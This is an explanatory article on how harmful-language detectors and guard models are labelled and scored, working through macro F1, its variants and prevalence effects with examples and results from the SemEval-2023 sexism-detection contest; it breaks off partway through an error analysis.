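# Macro F1 for Subcategories of Harmful Language, and How Disputed Labels Distort It

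## How harmful-language detectors are labelled and scored

A harmful-language detector is a program that labels a text as harmful or harmless. Its builders decide which harms to cover, such as insults, threats, contempt for an ethnic group, or instructions for self-injury. Many detectors also name the kind of harm. Researchers often grade that second task with macro F1, the unweighted average of a score from 0 to 1 for each kind of harm. Detectors tend to score lower on naming the kind of harm than on spotting harm at all. A low average can come from a weak detector or from the way people built the test.

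### Who needs to know the kind of harm

Social media platforms use automated detectors to moderate more content than human staff could review. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them automatically and without human review, according to the company's transparency report, as cited in Drecksler's *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). These figures cover all types of uploads, so text detectors accounted for only some of the removals.

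Platforms often need to know more than whether a post is harmful, partly because of the law. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a platform that removes a post to give reasons, including the legal or contractual ground and any use of automated means. The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) records one case, in which TikTok removed a text on 18 May 2026, the day its author posted it. The decision was fully automated and the stated ground was "Harassment and Bullying", so software must have matched the text to that rule. Categories also shape the public statistics. Platforms used to sort their moderation decisions in their own ways, but the European Commission has since imposed a common template for transparency reports, which platforms first used in February 2026.

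The kind of harm also affects how a post is handled. Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* that the choice between a warning, a deletion and a suspended account often depends on how severe the post is. Police forces and the non-profit centres that collect reports of hate speech want to know which groups it targets, and which posts may break criminal law or point to an immediate danger.

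Companies that run language models also use detectors, called guard models, to screen what users send to the language model or what it answers. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, describes how guard models are usually used. The guard model labels the user's prompt and then the response, whole or piece by piece as the language model generates it, and may attach a category such as violent crime to whatever it flags. OpenAI offers a free detector of this sort that returns one overall flag and separate results for 13 categories. Its guide advises developers to start with the overall flag and then use the categories for logging, routing and human review.

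Of those 13 categories, one covers people who express an intention to harm themselves, and another covers instructions for self-harm. A developer would presumably want to offer help in the first case and block the text in the second, so routing depends on the category. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), an audit of 17 safety taxonomies, codes the first category as describing the user's state and the second as describing output.

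*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that scores for each fine category show developers where a guard model fails. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists such scores from tests run in 2024. They measure the area under the precision-recall curve, a metric related to F1, and range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, a gap that a single overall score would hide.

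### From annotators to a gold label

Researchers grade a detector on texts whose correct labels they already have, usually supplied by people. Labelling begins with a taxonomy, a list of defined categories and subcategories from which the detector must choose. There is no standard taxonomy. The self-harm category of Llama Guard, a family of guard models from Meta, covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm, while Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety defines its category as language related to physical actions meant to injure oneself. A survivor's account of an old injury seems to fit the second definition but not the first.

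*SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes how data was labelled and systems were scored in a contest on detecting online sexism, part of a yearly series of language-processing contests called SemEval. The taxonomy has three levels. A comment is either sexist or not, each sexist comment belongs to one of four categories, and the categories are divided into 11 subcategories, such as threats of harm or backhanded compliments. The organisers wanted the subcategories to be mutually exclusive and to cover all sexist content.

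The team then needed enough examples of each subcategory. Abuse may make up as little as 0.1 percent of what people post, so a random sample would have contained very little sexism. The team instead used keywords and the scores of existing detectors to search Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Of the 20,000 comments in the final dataset, about 24 percent were sexist. Some subcategories were still tiny, and the test portion has 205 descriptive attacks on women but only 16 threats of harm and 14 cases of condescending advice.

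Nineteen annotators, all women, labelled the comments after passing a screening test of 200 entries. The organisers gave them guidelines with definitions, examples and edge cases, and asked them to apply those guidelines instead of their own beliefs. Three annotators labelled each comment. If they disagreed on whether it was sexist, an expert decided. Experts decided the category and subcategory only if all three annotators chose differently. The result is the gold label, which researchers treat as correct when they score a detector.

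So when annotators split two to one over the subcategory, the test set recorded the majority's choice. The team published the individual annotations, but the contest scored detectors only against the gold labels, which don't distinguish disputed items (texts to which annotators gave different labels) from those on which everyone agreed.

Other teams choose gold labels differently. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of tweets in African languages, required two votes out of three or three out of four. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful reasoning by language models, had eight annotators discuss their disagreements and refine the definitions before a majority vote. A language model then labelled the rest of the data using the human examples. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 14 in which a single annotator labelled some or all of the texts.

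Teams also differ on how many labels a text may carry. In a single-label task each text gets exactly one, and in a multi-label task it may get several. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) used both approaches on the same 3,000 posts from the social network Mastodon. Annotators labelled each post three times, first as benign or harmful, then with exactly one of benign, toxic, spam or negative, and finally with as many of those four as applied. Only the third version allows a post to be labelled both toxic and negative. Bäumler and colleagues consider the single-label approach a poor fit for hate speech, because one message can attack several groups at once and, in Germany, may break several criminal provisions. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes an intermediate scheme of 13 categories, in which every harmful video gets a primary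 category and annotators may add a secondary one.

### Scoring a detector: a worked example

Suppose a single-label test set contains 1,000 harmful posts. Of these, 700 have the gold label insult, 250 identity attack (abuse aimed at a group such as a religion or ethnicity) and 50 threat. A detector assigns each post to one of these three subcategories. The confusion matrix is the table of its answers against the gold labels.

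| Gold label | Detector: insult | Detector: identity attack | Detector: threat | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 650 | 45 | 5 | 700 |
| Identity attack | 60 | 185 | 5 | 250 |
| Threat | 30 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 740 | 235 | 25 | 1,000 |

The diagonal cells count correct answers, and every other cell counts one type of mistake. For example, the 30 in the bottom row are threats that the detector labelled as insults. Support is the number of test items whose gold label is a given class. The term appears in *sklearn.metrics.precision_recall_fscore_support*, the manual page for a function in the scikit-learn software library. Prevalence is a class's share of the dataset, here 70, 25 and 5 percent.

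Three formulas give the score for one class:

precision = correct answers for the class ÷ all items to which the detector gave that label

recall = correct answers for the class ÷ support

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For threats, precision is 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60 and recall is 15 ÷ 50 = 0.30. A detector can score high on one and low on the other. Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6 percent of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 proved correct. That is a kind of precision, and it doesn't measure how many harmful posts TikTok's systems missed.

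F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower value than the ordinary average. For threats, precision is 0.60 and recall is 0.30, so F1 is (2 × 0.60 × 0.30) ÷ (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.40, while the ordinary average is 0.45. F1 also equals twice the number of items the detector correctly put in the class, divided by the sum of the class's support and the total number of items the detector put in it. For threats, that is 30 ÷ (50 + 25) = 0.40.

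| Subcategory | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Identity attack | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Threat | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

There are three common ways to turn these into one number.

Micro F1 ignores the classes and pools the counts. Each mistake is a false positive for one class (the detector gave a label it should not have) and a false negative for another (it failed to give the right one). With 850 correct answers and 150 mistakes, the formula is

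micro F1 = 2 × 850 ÷ (2 × 850 + 150 + 150) = 0.85

Opitz (2024) proves in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* that micro F1 equals accuracy, the share of correct answers, when every item has one true and one predicted label. In a multi-label task the two can differ, because the detector may give a text too many labels or too few.

Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores of all n classes:

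macro F1 = (F1 of class 1 + … + F1 of class n) ÷ n = (0.90 + 0.76 + 0.40) ÷ 3 = 0.69

(Some papers give the same name to another formula, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall.)

Weighted F1 multiplies each class's F1 by its prevalence before adding:

weighted F1 = 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.76 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.84

Weighted F1 is close to micro F1 because insults dominate both. Macro F1 is much lower because the 50 threats count for as much as the 700 insults. If the detector had labelled the 15 threats it got right as insults too, and so recognised no threats at all, micro F1 would fall only from 0.85 to 0.84, while macro F1 would fall from 0.69 to 0.55.

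That sensitivity to small classes is the usual reason for choosing macro F1. Kirk and colleagues picked it "to account for imbalance between classes", while the scikit-learn documentation warns that macro averaging "does not take label imbalance into account". Both statements are right. The average contains no adjustment for class size, so a big class cannot outweigh a small one, though the F1 of each class still depends on prevalence. According to *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), the winning team in that year's GermEval, a German contest series, still gave its results on harmful tweets in macro F1.

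Macro F1 also depends on which classes are averaged. The invented test set contains only harmful posts, as do the category and subcategory tasks in the sexism contest. Other test sets include a large harmless class, which is often easy to classify and can raise the average. scikit-learn lets users leave such a class out. If they list a class that never occurs in the data, it adds a zero to the macro average.

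All of these measures treat the gold label as the truth, so it helps to know how far the annotators agreed with one another. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people who call nearly everything an insult will often match by luck. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The best known, Cohen's kappa, compares two annotators:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

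A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the confusion matrix above showed the labels of two people, they would agree on 85 percent of the posts. Chance agreement is found by multiplying the two people's shares for each class and adding the products: 0.70 × 0.74 + 0.25 × 0.235 + 0.05 × 0.025, or about 0.58. Kappa is then 0.64. In a real case with only two labels, toxic and non-toxic, *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) reports a raw agreement of 94 percent and a kappa of 0.87. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels.

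### What can explain the 0.40?

The detector may well be bad at threats, since it missed 35 out of 50. But with only 50 threats, a few posts can change the F1 noticeably. If the detector had correctly labelled five of the threats it missed, the F1 would be 0.50.

The taxonomy could also explain the errors. "Someone ought to shut you up for good" is an insult to one reader and a threat to another, and both readings are fair if the guidelines don't cover such sentences. The gold labels may also be at fault. Perhaps, for most of the 30 threats that the detector labelled as insults, two trained annotators chose "threat" and a third chose "insult". The detector would then have agreed with one of the three annotators, but F1 would still count each of those answers as a full error.

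A subcategory could get a score like 0.40 because of a problem with the detector, the sample, the category definition or the labels, and the confusion matrix could be the same in each case.

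## Mathematical analysis: what macro F1 rewards

Most researchers who choose macro F1 want small classes to count as much as large ones, because a rare harm can matter most.

### The case for equal weight

*Hate Speech Detection* (2018) notes that earlier studies had mostly reported micro averages. Hateful posts are a small part of what people write, so a detector can get nearly all of its micro F1 from harmless posts. *Selecting and combining complementary feature representations and classifiers for hate speech detection* (2022) still describes micro averaging as the usual practice, but prefers macro F1 because a micro score can hide poor results on minority classes. *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference* (2022) makes a similar point about accuracy. If 70 percent of a dataset carries one label, a program that always gives that label is right 70 percent of the time without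 learning anything.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for guard models, calling macro F1 a reliable proxy for performance on "rare, critical threats". Its benchmark covers 15 categories of harm. Of the 10,647 harmful conversations that belong to a single category, 2,259 fall under hate speech, discrimination and harassment, and only 70 under child abuse. A detector that never recognised child abuse would lose at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on these 10,647 conversations, but up to 6.7 points of macro F1.

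In their results, two small guard models trained on the benchmark's own categories, Qwen3Guard-0.6B and LlamaGuard3-1B, had almost the same F1 for spotting unsafe conversations (89.8 and 89.9 percent) and almost the same micro F1 for naming the harm (69.8 and 70.0 percent). Their macro F1 scores, however, were 62.7 and 67.6 percent. A developer who saw only the pooled scores would miss that Qwen3Guard-0.6B is clearly worse on some of the smaller categories.

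The gap between micro and macro F1 can reveal weak performance on rare classes. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares the two scores on three datasets from outside this field. On Covertype, a set of forest types of very uneven size, micro F1 was 0.89 and macro F1 was 0.84, so the classifiers did worse on the rare types. Macro F1 was slightly higher on a set of dry beans, and the two scores agreed to within 0.0001 on a set of letters with nearly equal classes. The gap doesn't show which class the classifier handles poorly. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a three-class example with a micro F1 of 80.0 percent and a macro F1 of 75.7 percent, where only the class-by-class results show that the detector caught just half of one class.

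Equal weighting is a poor measure of severity, though. In the sexism contest, threats of harm and condescending advice are both tiny subcategories, and each contributes one eleventh of the macro F1. Because every listed class counts equally, the people who draw up the taxonomy also set the weights. Mo and colleagues started with 19 categories and merged several that often occurred together, including hate speech and discrimination. Before the merger, those two would have made up 2/19 of the score, and afterwards they shared 1/15.

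### Five properties

Opitz criticizes researchers for asking for a "macro" measure without saying what they expect of it. He turns the usual expectations into five properties that a measure either has or lacks.

- Monotonicity: one more correct answer never lowers the score, and one more error never raises it.
- Class sensitivity: the score can depend on which class an answer concerns, and not only on whether the answer is right.
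- Class decomposability: the score is an unweighted mean of scores for the individual classes.
- Prevalence invariance: the score stays the same if a class becomes more or less common while the detector makes the same proportion of each kind of error on it.
- Chance correction: on a large dataset, no random guesser can score above a known limit that depends only on the number of classes.

Macro F1 has four of the five properties. Monotonicity follows from the formula for a class's F1, which is twice its correct answers divided by the sum of its support and the number of items given its label. An extra error increases the denominator for two classes without adding a correct answer, so their F1 scores fall or stay at zero. An extra correct answer adds two to both the numerator and the denominator of its class's F1, which can't lower a fraction that is at most 1.

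Random guessing gives, on average, a macro F1 of at most 1 divided by the number of classes. With three subcategories the limit is 0.33, reached only by guessing each label as often as it occurs. Guessing the three labels equally often on the invented test set gives about 0.27. With 11 subcategories the limit is 0.09, so a macro F1 of 0.3 on a long taxonomy is far better than guessing, even if it looks low beside a binary score.

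Macro F1 lacks prevalence invariance, the property that comes closest to what people mean by treating all classes equally.

### More threats, lower score

If the 1,000-post test set had five times as many threats and the detector behaved as before, it would still label 60 percent of threats as insults, 10 percent as identity attacks and 30 percent correctly. The row for threats would change from 30, 5 and 15 to 150, 25 and 75.

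| | Precision, 50 threats | F1, 50 threats | Precision, 250 threats | F1, 250 threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Identity attack | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Threat | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Macro F1 | | 0.69 | | 0.67 |

Recall for each class stays the same because it depends only on how the detector labels that class's members, but precision changes. The detector still mistakes ten insults and identity attacks for threats, but it now labels 75 threats correctly instead of 15, so the precision for threats rises. It also mislabels 150 threats as insults, up from 30, which lowers the precision for insults even though the detector has not become any worse on that class. The F1 for threats goes up, the F1 scores for insults and identity attacks go down, and macro F1 drops from 0.69 to 0.67.

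Changing the number of threats can raise or lower macro F1. With only 10 threats, of which the detector catches three, the F1 for threats is 0.26 and macro F1 is 0.65. So the same detector scores 0.65, 0.69 or 0.67 depending on how many threats the researchers collected, even before accounting for the statistical noise that comes with so few examples.

The mix of classes in a harmful-language test set often reflects how the team searched for abuse, so two teams with identical detectors can publish different macro F1 scores. An F1 score for threats measured on an enriched test set will usually overstate the detector's performance on a real platform, where threats are much rarer.

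Opitz proposes a correction he calls prevalence calibration. Before computing any metric, the researcher rescales the confusion matrix so that every class has the same number of items. On the invented test set, this lowers macro F1 to 0.63, whether the set contains 10, 50 or 250 threats. The result is comparable across test sets, but it measures performance as if threats were as common as insults.

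He also gives a way to apply test results to another setting. The expected precision for a class is its recall times its expected prevalence, divided by the share of posts the detector gives that label. If 1 percent of a platform's posts are threats and the detector labels 2 percent of posts as threats, a recall of 0.30 implies a precision of 0.30 × 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.15. The calculation assumes that recall is the same on the platform as on the test set, which is optimistic when the language differs.

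### Two formulas with one name

A group at Heidelberg came across a table in a paper where 18 class F1 scores did not average out to the macro F1 printed beside them. As Heidelberg University's *Macro F1 and macro F1* recounts, the paper's authors had used another formula. They had averaged precision over the classes, averaged recall over the classes, and taken the harmonic mean of the two averages:

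F1 of averages = 2 × macro precision × macro recall ÷ (macro precision + macro recall)

*Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), an overview for practitioners, defines macro F1 this way. Scikit-learn's guide, *Metrics and scoring*, instead uses the mean of the class F1 scores and warns that both versions occur in the literature.

On the invented test set, macro precision is 0.76 and macro recall is 0.66, so the F1 of averages is 0.70, while the mean of class F1 scores is 0.69. Opitz and Burst (2019) prove in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the F1 of averages is never lower than the mean of class scores, that the two are equal only when precision equals recall in every class, and that the gap, only 0.01 here, can come arbitrarily close to 0.5.

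An extreme case shows where the gap comes from. A detector labels 10,200 posts, of which 100 are threats and 10,100 are insults. It labels all the threats correctly but also calls 10,000 of the insults threats, so it is right about only 200 posts, or about 2 percent. For threats, recall is 1 and precision is about 0.01. For insults, precision is 1 and recall is about 0.01. Each class therefore has an F1 of about 0.02, and so does their mean. But macro precision and macro recall are both (0.01 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.505, so the F1 of averages is also 0.505. Averaging first lets the high precision for insults offset the low precision for threats. The ordinary macro F1 avoids this because it combines each class's precision only with that class's recall.

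Skewed errors, where the detector overuses some labels and underuses others, therefore raise the F1 of averages. They can also change which detector scores higher. In one pair of examples from Heidelberg, two classifiers sort 30,000 items from three equally common classes, and both get 12,000 right. One gives the middle label to half of all items, and the other gives it to four fifths. The second classifier has a lower mean of class F1 scores (0.36 versus 0.40) but a higher F1 of averages (0.47 versus 0.41).

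Such gaps are smaller in ordinary use. When Opitz and Burst simulated classifiers of varying quality on moderately uneven data, the two formulas differed by up to two percentage points. With random guessing on data split 95 to 5, the typical difference was 0.13. But contests are often decided by less than two points, and confusion between the formulas has already caused trouble for at least one team. Opitz quotes participants in a 2023 SemEval contest who trained and checked their system with one macro F1 before learning that the organisers computed the other.

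Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of class F1 scores, which seems right for subcategories of harm. Detectors tend to have high precision but low recall on rare harms, and the F1 of averages inflates scores most when precision and recall are unbalanced in this way.

### Macro recall, weighted F1 and the Matthews coefficient

If macro F1 fails the strict test of equal treatment, some other single number might do better. Macro recall is the plain mean of the class recalls, 0.66 on the invented test set. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) resembles Cohen's kappa. It takes accuracy minus chance agreement and divides by a term that depends on how unevenly the gold labels and the detector's answers are spread:

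MCC = (accuracy − chance agreement) ÷ √[(1 − sum of squared gold shares) × (1 − sum of squared predicted shares)]

For the 1,000 posts, this is (0.85 − 0.578) ÷ √(0.445 × 0.397), or about 0.65. The table compares the measures and lists Opitz's verdicts and the scores before and after the fivefold increase in threats.

| Measure | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Chance-corrected | Score, 50 threats | Score, 250 threats |
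|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (micro F1) | yes | no | no | no | no | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | no | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| MCC | no | yes | no | no | yes | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Macro recall | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Macro F1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| F1 of averages | yes | yes | no | no | yes | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The two versions of macro F1 move in opposite directions when the threats multiply, which is a good reason to print the formula.

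Weighted F1 does worst, and can even rise when the detector makes another mistake. Suppose a detector labels 10 threats correctly but labels 90 insults as identity attacks. Weighted F1 is 0.100. If an eleventh threat is added and the detector labels it an identity attack, the F1 for threats falls to 0.95, but threats now have a larger share of the weight, so weighted F1 rises to 0.104. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy. MCC has a similar flaw, and he gives a matrix in which added errors raise it from 0 to 0.07.

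Macro recall has all five properties. It is the chance that the detector correctly labels a post drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), whose title is another name for macro recall, argues for using it to choose a "judge", a classifier that decides whether a language model's answer breaks a rule. In one of the paper's cases, 83 of 1,000 answers were real safety violations. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B has the higher macro F1 (0.71 to 0.68), but Judge A has the higher macro recall (0.81 to 0.75).

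The paper calls A the better judge, and A is better for the paper's purpose of comparing how often language models break the rules. The paper shows that the difference a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by a factor equal to the judge's recall on violations minus its false-alarm rate. This factor rises and falls with macro recall. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing the judge by macro recall picked the best one 75.2 percent of the time, against 70.7 percent for macro F1 and 67.5 percent for accuracy.

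If moderators must check every flag, the 16 extra violations A catches may not justify its 64 extra false alarms. Macro recall also changes little when a detector wrongly assigns many posts to a small class. If the detector in the invented test set relabelled 70 of its correctly labelled insults as threats, precision for threats would fall from 0.60 to 0.16. Macro recall would fall by only 0.03, because 70 posts are a tenth of the insults, while macro F1 would fall by 0.08. Where a threat label can lead to a suspended account or a call to the police, this greater sensitivity is a reason to keep macro F1 despite its dependence on prevalence.

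Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, rejects averaging F1 over classes. Recall is a share of the posts that belong to a class, and precision is a share of the posts a system assigns to it. F1 divides the number of correctly assigned posts by the average size of these two groups. Powers argues that a mean of F1 scores has no clear meaning because that average is not the size of any actual group. He also objects that F1 can favour systems that always give the most common answer. The word "water" is a noun about 90 percent of the time, so a program that always labels it a noun gets 100 percent recall and 90 percent precision.

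His example counts against the F1 of a single class more than against macro F1, because F1 is 0.95 for nouns but 0 for verbs, and the average is 0.47. His complaint about meaning is harder to answer, since macro recall is a probability that can be stated in a sentence and macro F1 isn't. Opitz more charitably reads macro F1 as combining two aims, being right about many classes and using each label about as often as it occurs in the test set.

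### Conventions that change the number

Even with the formula settled, researchers have to make choices that papers often leave out.

If a detector never uses the label "threat", its precision for threats is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The count formula still gives an F1 of 0, which is the sensible result. Leaving threats out of the average for this reason would raise the invented detector's macro F1 from 0.55 to 0.83.

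When a class appears in neither the gold labels nor the detector's answers, even the count formula gives 0 ÷ 0. By default, scikit-learn's *f1_score* then counts the class as 0, but users can count it as 1 or leave it out. Suppose a taxonomy has 11 subcategories, one of which never occurs in a small test set, and a detector never predicts that class and scores 0.60 on each of the other ten. Its macro F1 is 0.55 if the missing class counts as 0, 0.64 if it counts as 1, and 0.60 if it is left out.

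The software's choice of classes can also distort a comparison. Unless the user supplies a list, the function averages over every label that occurs in the gold labels or in the detector's answers. If one detector uses the absent eleventh label once and another never does, the first detector's average includes an extra zero, so the two scores are means over different numbers of classes.

How harmless text is treated makes a larger difference. We can add 9,000 harmless posts to the invented 1,000 and assume that the detector passes 8,700 of them but wrongly labels 200 as insults, 70 as identity attacks and 30 as threats. Its answers on the harmful posts stay the same.

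| What the researcher scores | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Harmful posts only, three subcategories | 0.69 |
| All posts, three subcategories | 0.58 |
| All posts, three subcategories and "not harmful" | 0.68 |

All three rows describe one detector. The first leaves out every false alarm on harmless text. The second counts them, and the F1 for threats falls to 0.29, because 30 false alarms are a lot for a class of 50. The third adds a class with an F1 of 0.98, which raises the macro average and hides most of that drop. Mo and colleagues use the first method, scoring categories only on conversations whose gold label is unsafe. They do this to separate naming a harm from noticing one, and they report the safe/unsafe scores alongside. This design is reasonable as long as nobody quotes the category score alone as a forecast of how the guard model will perform on ordinary traffic.

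The last convention is the decision threshold. Many detectors give each post a score from 0 to 1 for every category and assign the label when the score passes a threshold. In a multi-label task, each category can have its own threshold, and researchers can choose the ones that give the highest macro F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that when the scores are calibrated, the best threshold for a category is half the highest F1 that the detector can reach on it. Calibrated means that, for example, 20 percent of the posts with a score of 0.2 belong to the category.

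In the count formula, flagging one more post that has probability s of being a true positive adds 2s to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 exactly when s is more than half the current F1. To maximise macro F1, a detector whose best F1 is 0.90 for insults and 0.40 for threats should flag insults when their probability is above 0.45 and threats when it is above 0.20. Macro F1 thus rewards accusing people of threats on weaker evidence than for insults, because the detector is worse at recognising threats.

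The rule gives absurd results when a detector cannot distinguish threats from other posts, because the best policy for F1 is then to flag every post. If the prevalence of threats is b, this gives an F1 of 2b ÷ (1 + b), or 0.095 at 5 percent prevalence, whereas flagging nothing gives 0. Lipton and colleagues saw this happen when assigning biomedical articles subject terms from a vocabulary of 26,853. With thresholds tuned for macro F1, their system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. This did not happen with thresholds tuned for micro F1.

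Equal weights don't give labels equal influence on macro F1. By the same formula, flagging everything earns an F1 of 0.67 on a label that half the items carry and 0.18 on one that a tenth of them carry, for an average of 0.42. A team optimizing macro F1 then has more to gain from the rare label, since a perfect score on it raises the average to 0.83, while a perfect score on the common label raises it only to 0.59.

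Tuned thresholds also tie a score to the test set on which researchers tuned them. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) reports simulations in which, as the rare event's frequency fell from one case in 100 to one in a million, the best cut-off for F1 rose from about 0.55 to about 0.99 in one setting. Those scores can't have been calibrated probabilities, for which the best F1 cut-off never exceeds 0.5. The best cut-off for MCC changed almost identically, so switching to MCC would not have helped.

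### How contests justify the measure

Opitz read 42 overview papers from five years of SemEval classification contests and found that macro F1 was the most common measure. Only 23.8 percent of the papers gave a formula. About one in nine gave what he considered a sensible argument for the choice of measure, 14.3 percent gave a weak one, typically that the labels were imbalanced, and 73.8 percent gave none or appealed to standard practice.

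Label imbalance alone is a weak reason for choosing a metric because it doesn't identify what the researcher wants to know. It could justify macro recall if the mix of classes on the platform is uncertain, macro F1 if false alarms in small classes matter too, or even accuracy if the detector will face the same imbalance in use.

The choice of measure can decide which system wins a contest. Opitz rescored a 2017 contest on sentiment in tweets, which the organisers had ranked by macro recall. Two systems shared first place with 68.1 percent. By macro F1, one of those winners falls behind three other systems. The system that officially came fifth has the highest accuracy. It also had the most even recall of the top five, between 64 and 70 percent on all three classes, while one winner's recall ranged from 51 to 88 percent. Opitz advises organisers to print the formula, report more than one measure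 and accept several winners when the case for a single measure is weak.

### Imbalance and disagreement are separate problems

Subcategories of harm tend to be uneven in size and open to interpretation. Choosing macro F1 to handle the uneven sizes does not help when annotators disagree. If a team collected 333 insults, 333 identity attacks and 333 threats, the classes would be balanced, and macro and micro F1 would probably be close. Annotators would still split over "Someone ought to shut you up for good", and a detector whose prediction matched the minority label would still be marked fully wrong.

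The formula cannot account for how annotators split on a post, because the confusion matrix records one gold label per post in a single-label task. Opitz's definitions allow fractions in the cells, so researchers could instead enter the share of annotators who chose each label.

Macro F1 doesn't depend on which set of labels is the gold one. Swapping the detector's answers with the gold labels in the 1,000-post table exchanges each class's precision and recall, so the class F1 scores don't change and macro F1 is still 0.69. Powers notes that F1 reinvents an older statistic for comparing two raters, and he thinks it is a bad fit for testing a machine against the truth. For disputed subcategories, it may be better to treat F1 as a comparison of two raters. An F1 of 0.40 for threats then measures how far the detector and the gold labels agree on which posts are threats.

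## Shared-task results: high scores for detecting harm, low scores for naming its kind

Most published scores for subcategories of harm come from shared tasks, contests in which organisers release one dataset and many teams submit their detectors' answers on test posts whose gold labels they haven't seen. SemEval-2023 Task 10, the sexism contest described earlier, is especially useful because its organisers scored detectors at three levels of detail and then studied the errors.

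### The sexism contest

Kirk and colleagues had three trained annotators label each of 20,000 comments, and experts ruled on some of the disagreements. The organisers used 14,000 comments for training, 2,000 for development and 4,000 for testing. The test set included 970 sexist comments.

| Category | Subcategory | Training posts | Test posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and incitement | Threats of harm | 56 | 16 |
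| | Incitement and encouragement of harm | 254 | 73 |
| Derogation | Descriptive attacks | 717 | 205 |
| | Aggressive and emotive attacks | 673 | 192 |
| | Dehumanising attacks and sexual objectification | 200 | 57 |
| Animosity | Casual use of gendered slurs and insults | 637 | 182 |
| | Gender stereotypes and "immutable" differences | 417 | 119 |
| | Backhanded compliments | 64 | 18 |
| | Condescending explanations or unwelcome advice | 47 | 14 |
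| Prejudiced discussion | Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 75 | 21 |
| | Supporting systemic discrimination | 258 | 73 |

Derogation means open attacks on women. Animosity is subtler and includes remarks framed as compliments, while prejudiced discussion denies or excuses discrimination.

Teams could enter a detector at any of the three levels, and a different team won each one. All scores are macro F1.

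| | Sexist or not | 4 categories | 11 subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test posts | 4,000 | 970 | 970 |
| Ranked systems | 84 | 69 | 63 |
| Always giving the most common label | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Organisers' best baseline | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Median system | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Best system | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The systems also differed more from one another at the finest level. The middle half scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on the binary task, and between 0.32 and 0.48 on the 11 subcategories.

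As a baseline, the organisers trained DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model, on the labelled comments. In one version they first gave it extra general training on two million unlabelled comments from Reddit and Gab. The binary score was 0.8235 either way, but the score on 11 subcategories rose from 0.15 to 0.32. Both runs used the same test posts, definitions and gold labels, so the whole rise came from the extra training.

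### Comparing scores over 2, 4 and 11 classes

Kirk and colleagues conclude that high binary scores hide detectors' failure to tell forms of sexism apart. The table supports this conclusion, but the drop from 0.87 to 0.56 doesn't measure how much harder the finer-grained task is.

One reason is that the organisers scored the lower two levels only on the 970 comments whose gold label was sexist. They withheld those test posts until the binary round was over, because a post's presence in the set gave away its binary label. A detector on a real platform has to find the sexist posts itself. If its first stage does so with precision and recall of 0.80, and its errors fall evenly across the subcategories, a second stage with an F1 of 0.56 on known sexist posts would reach only about 0.45 on the full stream. This is because a fifth of the sexist posts would never reach the second stage, and a fifth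 of the posts it received would not be sexist.

The number of classes also affects the scores, since random guessing can score at most 0.50 with two classes, 0.25 with four and 0.09 with eleven. Subtracting that limit from each winning score, and dividing by the distance from the limit to 1, gives 0.75, 0.64 and 0.52. The drop from the first level to the last shrinks from 0.31 to 0.23. After this rough allowance for guessing, and with harmless posts removed, naming the kind of sexism still looks harder than spotting it.

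### What the best systems got wrong

The organisers studied the errors of the ten best systems at each level. On the binary task, all ten misclassified the same 162 of the 4,000 test posts. They flagged 62 posts that the gold labels marked as not sexist and missed 100 marked as sexist.

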